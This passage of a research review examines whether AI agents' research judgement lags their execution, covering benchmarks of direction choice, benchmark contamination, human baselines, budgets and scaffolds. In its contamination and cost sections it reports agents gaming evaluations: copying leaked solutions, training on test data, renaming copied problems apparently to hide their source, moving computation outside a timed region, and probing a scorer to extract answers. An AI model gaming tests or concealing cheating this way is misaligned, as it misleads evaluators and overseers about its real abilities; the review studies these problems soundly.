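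Mahajan and colleagues caution that their measure, how quickly a paper gathers citations, may reflect famous authors or access to computing more than the quality of the idea. They included only published papers, so they could not test whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. They also required at least 20 citations, which removed the least-cited papers and left a narrower range that is harder to rank. They had no human baseline, so they concluded only that the models lacked superhuman taste, and thought it too risky to say that the models were worse than people.

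Papers often say what their authors would like to do next, so research judgement can be tested against those plans without waiting for citations. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models the goal and results of a machine-learning project and two possible next directions to choose between. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The test used 80 pairs from 19 papers, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

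The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for between 45.0% and 67.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In a pilot study, ten people chose it 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, where guessing gives 50%. The figures can be put on the same footing, because a model that changes its answer with the order picks the authors' direction exactly half the time:

single-order agreement = agreement in both orders + ½ × share of changed answers.

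The published ranges imply that the highest-scoring model changed its answer on 12.5% to 17.5% of pairs, so its single-order agreement was about 75%, well above the human figure. By the same calculation, the lowest-scoring model's single-order agreement was between 54% and 60%.

This comparison gives no sign that people did better than the models, but the comparison is rough. The people answered questions on only 23 of the 80 pairs, and a simple program that always chose the direction worded more like the project's description would score 80%. The models scored lower than that, but similar wording may still have helped them.

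Trehan and Chopra avoid treating the authors' recommendation as the right answer. Authors may list directions they never mean to pursue, or leave out their best idea to keep it from competitors. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models preferred the direction the authors had not chosen, whichever order the two were shown in. These models may have shared a good reason, or a bias from similar training. When models disagreed with the authors, they often chose testing a project at larger scale or in more settings over a new application of it, and either explanation could account for this.

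### Many ideas in few directions

A model's choices can each look reasonable and still contribute little if it keeps making the same ones. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five language models. Software turned each idea into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far apart the vectors were. Ideas from the same area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers. Combining ideas from different models raised the figure only to 0.570.

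The ideas also stayed closer to the five papers that each agent had started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers. Some of that difference follows from the design, because the agents started from all five papers, while a human paper qualified by citing just one, perhaps in passing. Four of the five models were small open ones, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the most concentrated ideas, so a stronger model does not automatically produce a wider range of ideas.

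*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) also found that models' ideas cluster around particular patterns, while human papers spread more widely. In Kanke's study, each of the four larger models worked on one paper about faster text generation twice, once alone and once as a team. All eight attempts began with the same check of the paper's correctness argument.

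That check may well have been worth running once. Narrowness is a fault only in a collection of ideas, and a single idea close to existing work can be the best one available. Human papers also come from thousands of people with different training, equipment and interests, so a fairer comparison for one model might be the ideas of a single research group. Narrowness becomes a problem when many laboratories rely on the same few models. If ten agents propose the same experiment, nine of the proposals add at most a replication.

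### The level of choice in each test

These tests concern different levels of direction choice, and few of them include people doing the same task:

| Study | Standard | Level of choice | People on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Expert preference | Problem and approach | Ten researchers |
| Kanke | Audited results | Next experiment | None |
| *IdeaTaste* | Later papers | Problem and approach | None, only published papers |
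| *TastyBench* | Citations | Approach to a shared problem | None |
| Trehan and Chopra | Authors' plans | Next direction in a project | Ten people, on some pairs |

TASTE comes closest to testing the choice of problem, because most of its pairs compare proposals about different questions. On those pairs, Fable 5 came within seven points of the researchers. It did much worse when both proposals answered the same question, where the choice is mostly between approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results in *IdeaTaste* lean the same way. But the difference in TASTE involves only 18 pairs and shrinks when the question is hidden. All the proposals also concerned AI safety, so the models never had to decide whether a field was worth entering.

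Kanke's agents were unimpressive at ranking their ideas for the next experiment, while the best models on TasteVal beat experts at choosing one. This could be because TasteVal lets a model see each result before choosing again, whereas Kanke's agents had to rank everything in advance.

Most models scored near chance on TASTE, which involved neither long projects nor poor scaffolds, so those can't explain the scores. Someone who thinks the gap is an artifact would have to argue instead that the researchers whose judgements set the standard agreed for reasons other than the quality of the proposals. Running both proposals in a sample of the TASTE pairs would help to settle whether they did.

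## Whether execution scores are inflated by benchmark contamination

The measured gap reflects both low scores for judgement and high scores for execution, and the execution scores may be inflated. Many benchmarks reuse old problems whose solutions are on the web, so a model may have seen the answers during training. An agent may also look up the answer during the test or break the rules of the task, for instance by training a model on the test data.

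Answers to benchmark tasks are often easy to look up. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, ran 40 web searches about 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in open-source software. Seven searches led directly to the solution and 23 led to part of it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used allowed such shortcuts, through either web search or project histories that contained the later fix. Agents do take these shortcuts. In an early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), they copied leaked code in 12% of attempts at one set of coding tasks, but those attempts made up 43% of the successful ones.

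However, an available shortcut does not prove that a score is inflated. Yang and colleagues audited nine benchmark setups and could not show that any route to the answers was fully closed, but they confirmed leaks in only four. For CORE-Bench Hard, which has been declared solved on its leaderboard, they could neither confirm a leak nor rule one out.

### MLE-bench and its original checks

MLE-bench is unusually exposed to contamination because its 75 tasks are finished Kaggle competitions. Most date from before 2023 and several from 2018 or earlier, according to *AutoMind* (2025). Contestants have published their code, and winners have explained their methods in forum posts. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so the benchmark's creators usually made a new test set from the public training data. The answers to many test questions are therefore public, and *CoMind* (2025)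 warns that publicly available models may have trained on them.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of contamination in GPT-4o and found that the model did no better on the competitions most familiar to it. The paper measured familiarity as the average probability GPT-4o assigned to each next token in a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. This probability tends to be higher for text a model saw in training.

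MLE-bench rewrote all 75 of its task descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. A plagiarism detector compared every medal-winning program with the top 50 public notebooks for its competition and found no copying.

These checks make heavy inflation unlikely for GPT-4o, but they could have missed a moderate effect. Given the standard errors (0.6 and 1.0 points), the true difference in scores between the two sets of descriptions could be as large as about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the model's score. The rewritten tasks also kept the same data, which a model might recognise. Popular competitions attract more discussion but also stronger contestants, so the tougher competition could hide any advantage from familiarity.

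Chan and colleagues made no guarantees about later models, and scores have since risen greatly. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on all 75 tasks, and it won medals in 73.3% of them. A screen for severe cheating left five tasks without a score. If all five would have earned medals without the screen, the figure would have been 80%, so the cheating it caught would have added at most about 7 points.

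Li and colleagues audited their own system, which runs on a DeepSeek model, and threw out 90,423 of its attempts. After these exclusions, it won medals in 80.0% of the tasks. On nine tasks, they had to discard the best result and all the work it built on, which lowered the medal on four, so the system's results would have been inflated without the audit.

Screens of this kind catch rule-breaking but do not detect whether a model remembers a winning solution. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) notes that many winning solutions predate current models' training data. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 familiarity and rewriting checks on a model that wins medals in most of the competitions.

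### Old competitions and new ones

The most direct test of contamination is to compare a model's scores on old public tasks and new private ones of similar difficulty. If remembering the old tasks helps the model, it should score lower on the new ones. Without similar difficulty, a lower score may only mean that the new tasks are harder.

In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent to this test for machine-learning engineering. They submitted agents' solutions to Kaggle itself for 15 of MLE-bench's easier competitions that still accept late entries. Six agents won a total of 18 medals on MLE-bench's own test sets, but nine on Kaggle's hidden test sets.

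Leaked test answers could explain this drop, but remembering a winning method can't, because the method would help on both test sets. MLE-bench's test set could also simply be easier, since its data were held back from the training set and resemble the rest of it, while Kaggle's hidden test data may differ. Luck also seems to matter a lot, since only three of the nine Kaggle medals were in competitions where the same agent had won a medal on MLE-bench.

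Kulibaba and colleagues then tested agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, and none won a medal. Their own agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat 14% of the human contestants, compared with 47.6% in the older competitions. Contamination may explain some of this difference. But the newer competitions had large prizes and seem to have been harder, and their contestants had modern tools, whereas the older leaderboards record what people could do years ago. The study can't separate these causes, and its agents are now more than a year old.

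*TML-Bench* (2026) is better designed to avoid contamination. It uses Kaggle competitions that began in late October 2025 or later, tests only models whose training data end before then, and turns off internet access. Comparing scores on those competitions with scores on older ones of similar difficulty would give a much cleaner estimate of contamination than any yet published for research engineering.

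### Disguising familiar software

The evidence of contamination is better for ordinary software engineering. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark's tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. If memory accounts for all 31, it added about 6 percentage points to the model's score on the 500-task benchmark.

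The same audit examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Memorization can therefore raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified while faulty tests lower it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Showing that a model remembers some tasks doesn't show how much its score depends on that memory. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by disguising the software. They reworded the problem, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it does. The bug and the tests stayed the same, so a programmer who had never seen the project should find the disguised version about as hard as the original.

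| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

The Gemini result probably overstates the usual effect, because Chen and colleagues tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

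The disguise might also have made the tasks harder for reasons unrelated to memory. To check, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. Subtracting the drop on new tasks from the drop on old ones gives an estimate of the inflation:

(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.3 − 17.3) = 11.2 percentage points.

This is the best public estimate of its kind, but the check on new tasks is weak because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110. On the old tasks, the disguise cut its score by a quarter. The same cut on the new tasks would have left it with 14 or 15 solved, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

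Most of the drop came from renaming, which can also remove the benefit of knowing a popular library's names. A programmer who has used Django for years finds bugs in it faster, so part of the 11 points may reflect useful knowledge of common software rather than memory of particular answers.

Yang and colleagues tried to isolate memory of the benchmark by asking GPT-4.1 which files a fix had changed, given only the project's name and a description of the bug. At least one of its three guesses was correct for 71% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 61% of similar bugs from the same projects that were not in the benchmark. With 100 pairs of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to +23 points, so the model may have been no better on the benchmark tasks.

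### Agents that train on the test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much effort it takes to prevent cheating on a research benchmark. Agents received a small language model that had only learned to predict text, and had to train it to do well on a target benchmark in an area such as mathematics or coding. They had one GPU for 10 hours and access to the web. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting somebody else's model.

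An AI judge flagged 23 violations by five agents. Some agents loaded the test set directly, while others copied test questions into files of supposedly synthetic examples. Claude Opus 4.6 once renamed functions in copied problems, apparently to hide their source. It was flagged 12 times in 84 runs, more than any other agent, and also had the highest score.

Runs that the judge flagged for cheating received the untrained model's score, which lowered Opus 4.6's average, so detected cheating can't explain why the agent came first. Only violations that the judge missed could have inflated the result. Even with any such inflation, Opus 4.6 scored only 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their developers had trained for general use.

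One of the benchmark's most impressive results should be treated with more caution. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, where the developer's own version scored 67%. In other runs, the same agent repeatedly trained on that test's questions, which are in a public file labelled as training data. The judge presumably cleared the 89% run, since a flagged run is given the untrained model's score, but Rank and colleagues accept that their judge makes mistakes.

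Newer agents have come closer to the developers' results. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used one of the same small models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.8%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. Contamination can exaggerate an agent's lead over people, but agents have no overall lead on this benchmark.

### Too high a score for a real skill

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity with the software inflates the scores but doesn't explain most of them, since the four models kept between 75% and 92% of their scores when the software was disguised. The disguise mostly made the models do more work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 100 actions per task instead of 46, mostly to explore the unfamiliar code. In one example, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same fix.

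Agents have also executed research well where no answer could have leaked. In the shadow evaluations, they completed the engineering for questions with no published answers, and in TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 ran experiments on private tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every run for cheating and manually confirmed what it flagged. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0.

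These results show that agents can execute some research they haven't memorised. They don't show how agents compare with people, because neither study had human engineers do the same programming. Claims that agents match or beat skilled people at execution still come mostly from benchmarks with human scores, and many of those benchmarks are public.

### When contamination flatters the choice of direction

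Contamination can also make agents look better at choosing research directions. For example, a model trained in 2026 might be given a 2024 paper and propose a follow-up that was published in 2025. A grader who checks what the field did next will credit the model with good taste, although it may only have reproduced the 2025 paper from its training data.

Contamination is a risk for many tests of research judgement because, as Jaffe and Sherburn note, most are retrospective. Any model in Trehan and Chopra's test that had been trained on the source papers could have recalled which direction the authors recommended. GPT-5 may likewise have recalled some of the leaderboard results that Mule and colleagues asked it to forecast.

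A model trained on the answers can't necessarily use them, though. The papers in TastyBench appeared well before the models it tested, but those models still predicted the papers' citations poorly. In IdeaTaste, newer models did not match more human ideas than older ones, although one might expect them to if they were repeating papers from their training data.

Asking graders to reward originality may not solve the problem. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) used AI graders that searched for earlier work before scoring an idea, but agreement with people gave less support to their originality scores than to any of their other scores. A grader that misses the earlier paper will count a remembered idea as new.

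MLE-bench probably rewards this kind of memory too. The most useful part of a winner's forum post is often the approach, such as which model to use or how to combine several. An agent that remembers the approach still has to write the program, train the models and fix the errors, so its medal may fairly reflect its execution, but it overstates the agent's ability to choose an approach. Contamination can therefore narrow the measured gap as well as widen it.

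### How much of the gap it could explain

Estimates of inflation depend on the generation of models. For GPT-4o in 2024, the checks on MLE-bench do not rule out inflation of about two points. For the models from 2025 and early 2026 that Chen and colleagues tested on all of SWE-bench Verified, the estimate is 6 to 11 points, some of which comes from ordinary familiarity with popular software. Kulibaba and colleagues found larger drops in scores for agents from 2025, but those drops have too many other possible causes to serve as estimates of inflation. No study has made a clean comparison for the strongest models of late 2026.

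Current agents would still score well after a pessimistic correction for contamination. If Opus 4.8's 73.3% on MLE-bench fell by a quarter, as GPT-5.4-mini's score did on disguised software, it would still win medals in about 55% of the competitions. If it fell by half, as in the late entries to Kaggle, the figure would be about 37%, more than twice the best agent's score in 2024. Both figures are only illustrations, because neither correction comes from a test of Opus 4.8 and stronger models may have memorized more.

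Contamination could explain part of the gap when the evidence for good execution is a public benchmark. It cannot explain why agents in the shadow evaluations built working experiments and then drew poor conclusions from them, because they did both on the same unpublished questions.

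## Whether agents and human experts are compared on equal terms

Even an uncontaminated agent score means little without a human score to compare it with. Unequal human baselines could widen the measured gap by making agents look both better at executing research and worse at choosing it.

### What a fair comparison has to match

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, but its rules for human baselines also suit research tasks. Developers who follow it report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. They also describe any differences between the human test and the model's. If they summarise the human scores differently from the model's, for example by taking the best score instead of the mean, they have to justify the difference.

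Research tasks need a longer list, because there are more ways to favour one side:

| Condition | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Expertise | People from a neighbouring field make the agent look stronger |
| Familiarity with the task | People who already know the problem have done some of the work in advance |
| Time | A short limit favours agents, which read and write faster |
| Computing and money | The side with more can run more experiments |
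| Tools and AI help | A person with a coding agent competes partly against the same model |
| Number of attempts | More attempts raise the best score without any gain in skill |
| Best or average | An average run usually loses to the best of several people |

Benchmark reports often omit a human baseline or the time limit people were given. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmark reports on models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. According to METR (2026), most of the good benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline at all, or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours.

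Familiarity with the task is hard to match even when evaluators try. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mostly from skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. But they know much less about each task than someone who does such work every day, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. METR therefore thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would need, and an overestimate makes agents look better than they should. But METR also averages only the successful attempts, which probably makes the human times too short.

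*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build other AI agents. Its comparison with humans depends on the AI help available to them and on how the attempts are summarized. Two people attempted each task and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The benchmark compares each human attempt with the average of three successful builds by an agent running on the same model. The results therefore measure what a person adds to Opus 4.8, but provide little evidence about how the model compares with people working alone.

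The agent scored below the better of two human attempts on most *AppSci-Bench* tasks, but this comparison favors the humans. If the agent and the people were equally good, with scores that followed the same bell curve, the better of two human attempts would still beat the average of three agent builds about 71% of the time. *AppSci-Bench* concludes that neither side is consistently ahead, which seems right. More generally, a single run by an agent exactly as good as the experts has a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating the best of n experts, which is why TasteVal's expert baseline is demanding.

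### How the budget can decide the winner

Whether agents or human experts score higher can depend on how much time they have. The best-known example is RE-Bench. When METR released it in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025).

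Agents write code quickly and can test something within minutes, while a person may still be reading. Later, agents run out of changes that help, while people keep finding more. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern in costs. Most tasks are either ones agents can do more cheaply than people or ones they can't do at all, so spending more on an agent brings diminishing returns sooner than spending more on people.

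METR (2026) describes two ways to handle the budget. An evaluator can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix a score and compare what each side spent to reach it. The second method gives no finite answer if the agent never reaches the target score. TasteVal's compute multiplier avoids this problem by using the weaker run's final score as the target.

Newer models do far better on RE-Bench's tasks. In the METR run logs collected by Stanford AIMS Lab, o1-preview succeeded in about 1% of its runs, GPT-5 in 38%, and Opus 4.6 in nearly all. Current agents may well outperform human experts at both of the original time budgets, but pass rates alone can't show this, because a model that always clears a fixed threshold might still score below people who have 32 hours.

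### A 52-fold speed-up and a 4-fold one

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3-fold on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold, and it calls Mythos Preview superhuman at this part of research.

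In the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic lists the 4-fold speed-up as a threshold equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. That is not the best a person could do, and the same person might get much further in a week, so the model's 52-fold speed-up does not show that it is 13 times as good as a person.

Speed-ups multiply, so it makes more sense to count doublings. A 4-fold speed-up is two doublings, and the model's average of 51.91 is

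log₂ 51.91 ≈ 5.7 doublings.

At a steady pace, a person would need about 2.85 times as long (5.7 ÷ 2), or between 11 and 23 hours, to match the model. This estimate favors the person, because the easiest improvements usually come first and some people might never reach 52-fold. Anthropic does not list the model's hours or costs beside these scores, so its progress per hour or per dollar is unknown.

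Anthropic warns against relying on the 52-fold figure because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Mythos Preview also cheated by moving the computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded trials with such problems and had people check the highest-scoring trials.

Other tasks in the same suite have thresholds that Anthropic estimates represent longer stretches of human work. Mythos Preview passed every 4-hour and 8-hour threshold, but only two of the three 40-hour thresholds. It missed the third on a task to write a compiler, where its program passed 77.2% of the complex tests and the threshold was 90%.

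### Two researchers and nine agents

Anthropic's study of weak models supervising stronger ones allows a fuller comparison, because more of the time and cost is known. In it, two researchers closed 23% of a performance gap and a team of agents closed 97%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, define the share of the gap recovered as

(S − W) ÷ (C − W),

where W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training with only the weak model's help. Suppose W is 60% and C is 80%. Recovering 23% of the gap means a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% means 79.4%.

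The human researchers and the agents had different tasks. The two researchers, who also coauthored the study, spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents could invent new methods, and they received the code for the earlier ones, so they could build on the researchers' work.

People also gave each of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a different broad starting direction, and each agent developed its own ideas within it. When Wen and colleagues assigned no directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. Some of the credit for the 97% therefore belongs to the people who assigned the directions.

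The agents could also submit unlimited solutions to a program that scored them on the test data, so they could tune their methods to that data. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. The best one worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only for mathematics.

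The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and cost about $18,000 in computing and model calls. The table below compares this with the researchers' time and cost, assuming an eight-hour day and a rate of $119 to $150 an hour. The lower rate is the one Jaffe and Sherburn use for their experts, and the higher is METR's rate for a junior AI researcher.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
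|---|---|---|
| Gap recovered | 23% | 97% |
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Combined working time | about 112 hours | 800 hours |
| Cost | about $13,000 to $17,000 in wages | about $18,000 |
| Points recovered per calendar day | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| Points recovered per 100 working hours | 21 | 12 |
| Points recovered per $1,000 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 5.4 |

The agents were about six times as fast in calendar time and recovered three to four times as much per dollar. But the people recovered more per working hour, unless each worked over 13 hours a day.

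Averages like these are unfair to the agents because they treat the last part of the gap as no harder to close than the first. It would be better to know how long the agents took to reach 23%, which was probably a small part of the 800 hours because they started with the researchers' code. The dollar figures also leave out the cost of the researchers' own computing, which would favour the agents if it were counted. They omit the staff time spent building the agents' environment and trying to block their cheats too, and including that would favour the researchers.

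The agents' discovery has not yet proved useful at full scale. Wen and colleagues took an idea that had recovered 78% of the gap on small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. The failure makes the discovery less valuable, but it doesn't show that people would have done better, because a method people had tuned on the same small models might have failed too.

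### When people become the better buy

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that avoids picking a single budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent. The agent would achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. By April 2026, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, so the agents had to improve on code that experts had already spent two years optimising.

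To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants. They estimated that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimates from the code, corrected against the contestants' estimates, came to about 16 hours for each 1%. METR valued this time at $150 an hour and rounded the result to $2,500 for each 1%.

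Six models then each had five days and up to $10,000, including computing costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, while $10,000 of human labour would make it about 4% faster at METR's rate.

Jaffe and Sherburn cite this work as evidence that agents are approaching experts in cost-effectiveness. METR reads it less optimistically, because a few thousand dollars is very little compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour it estimates had gone into the contest.

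The horizon depends heavily on how much human progress is assumed to cost. If 1% costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's estimate of this cost is probably too low. One contestant also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and made 18 improvements in that time. Adding an equal share of those hours to each of the six improvements in the interviews would roughly double the cost of 1%.

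The accounting also disadvantages the agents because their budget includes GPUs, while the human price covers only labour. GPUs took 70–90% of the money in most runs because each agent had continuous access to 32 of them. The contestants mostly worked on a single GPU, though, and each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR accepts that its setup was probably inefficient but doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons dramatically. Its results also leave out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, as The Decoder pointed out, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

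### Hours of work and months of work

The speed-up test compares agents with four to eight hours of one person's work, and the weak-to-strong study compares them with a week of work by two people. Studies of direction choice, such as the shadow evaluations, often compare them with finished papers, which represent months of work on ideas that had already succeeded.

When the human budgets for the two kinds of task are closer, the usual gap between execution and choice can disappear or even reverse. On NanoGPT, Opus 4.8 kept up with people to about $3,300, or 22 hours of an expert's time, but was well behind at $10,000, or 67 hours. TasteVal's experts cost $9,123 per run, which at $119 an hour is at most about 77 hours of work, and Opus 4.8 came close to the best of them at choosing experiments. Relative to people, the same model did worse on an optimisation task, which is usually counted as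 execution, than on a test of direction choice.

But NanoGPT tests the choice of ideas as well as execution. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and both contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The agents mainly adjusted numerical settings, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants that were largely combinations of the same few changes. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents may therefore have been weak at choosing an approach, even though they had a clear score to improve.

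The difference in time budgets is hard to correct for because a task's length affects which skills it tests. In a task of a few hours, most of the work is often coding and testing, but a longer task depends more on finding something new to try. Giving people and agents several weeks each would turn many execution tasks into tests of how well they choose research directions. A cleaner comparison of execution would give both sides the same number of weeks and the same list of experiments, chosen by somebody else.

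The gap looks wider when agents' execution is compared with one person's afternoon of work and their choice of research with a team's months of work. We don't know how much wider it looks in the shadow evaluations, because nobody has given another group of researchers the same two questions and six days. Many good researchers would also fail to write a publishable paper in that time. But the deadline can't fully explain the agents' failure, because they stopped looking for ideas with days left.

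Some tests of judgement also give agents less money or time than they could use. TasteVal's models, for example, cost far less than its experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its total cost rose by 53% and its compute multiplier rose by 38%, although the 95% confidence interval for the change in the multiplier runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. Nobody has yet tested a model on TasteVal with a budget equal to the experts' cost.

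An outside test of Mythos Preview, which had a stricter time limit, asked the model to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four, which the testers estimated would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week to think of, test and implement. The testers thought it missed the fifth because it had too little time and also tested hypotheses poorly, was overconfident and misjudged the quality of its own ideas. It might have found the fifth with more time, but nobody reran the test without the limit.

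## Whether agent software leaves models too little room to plan

More time helps an agent only if it uses the time well. That depends partly on its scaffold, which often determines what kind of step comes next. If the scaffold leaves little room for planning, an evaluator may conclude that the model has poor judgement when the scaffold kept it from showing what it can do.

### How a scaffold can discourage planning

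Some scaffolds take the most important planning decisions away from the model. In AIDE, a widely used scaffold for MLE-bench, the model writes a few programs at the start and repairs those that crash. *MLE-World* (2026) explains that the software then picks the best-scoring working program and prompts the model for one small change to it. A model that judges the whole approach to be wrong has almost no way to act on that judgment. *DCAS* (2026) calls such built-in rules implicit planning, because they determine how big each step is, when exploration stops and what happens after a failure.

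A scaffold that gives the model more freedom can still encourage small edits. If the software returns a score after every attempt, adjusting something that already works is the surest way to gain a little. *Iteris* (2026), which describes a system for research in computational mathematics, warns that an agent planning from the project's files may keep improving whichever route already looks most natural. The system therefore has a separate agent that tries side ideas before anyone knows whether they belong in the plan.

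Many scaffolds also set aside no time for reading. In TasteVal's standard scaffold, a model can sleep until its experiment finishes, which may take hours. A person would probably spend some of those hours reading papers or working out what to do if the experiment fails.

When a scaffold shortens the history of a long project, the agent may keep its current plan but lose its reasons for setting other ideas aside. In the shadow evaluations, agents lost some context each time a bug in OpenClaw forced a restart, which happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, because both projects failed in similar ways. The TabPFN paper did get the lower grade, but two runs on different questions can't show whether the extra restarts were the reason. In TasteVal's preliminary tests, models did no better with a much larger context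 window.

Finally, an agent may stop exploring because it has to deliver something. *When Context Hurts* (2026) tested this on software design by pressing agents to settle on a solution. Agents designing a task scheduler explored 62% less when the prompt supplied a skeleton of the code than when it was open-ended. Agents designing a memory cache explored just as much with either prompt, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

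A poor scaffold may do little harm when evaluators only compare models with each other. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which the ranking stayed stable even though exact scores became harder to predict. A poor scaffold matters more when evaluators compare agents with people, because it lowers only the agent's score.

### The shadow evaluation with another model and scaffold

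Kirgis and colleagues expected some people to blame an agent's failure on its scaffold. Before the runs, they asked their twelve collaborators to suppose that an agent had failed to meet even a moderate standard, and to say whether a stronger scaffold could have fixed the problem. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

The team therefore repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models, with the same limits on time and money. The model could divide the work among several agents, and the software showed it the instructions again at every turn. If the model stopped early, another copy reviewed the draft as a NeurIPS referee would, and the software gave the model the review and had it continue working.

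Nearly every failure recurred. The agent ran experiments too small to settle the question, contributed nothing new, and handed in a draft with badly formatted figures. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the OpenClaw agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

The repeat makes it unlikely that a quirk of OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 caused the failures. But it doesn't rule out scaffolds in general as a cause, because Codex received nearly the same instructions and the team spent less time adapting it.

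The failures may also have had different causes. The Opus agents dropped their ideas early and left most of their money unspent. The GPT agent's failure may have had more to do with how it budgeted than with its ideas. It kept trying new hypotheses and had spent most of its $3,000 by the time it tested one at scale. It ran out of money after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The team had also tried to fix the problems before the main runs. In two pilots, Opus 4.8 worked without reasoning, the text in which a model thinks through a problem before acting. The agents handed in papers within a few days that the team judged too poor to send to the experts. Extra-high reasoning did not fix the main failures, so too little thinking at each step explains only part of the result. The main runs did not use the highest setting because agents had often timed out on it.

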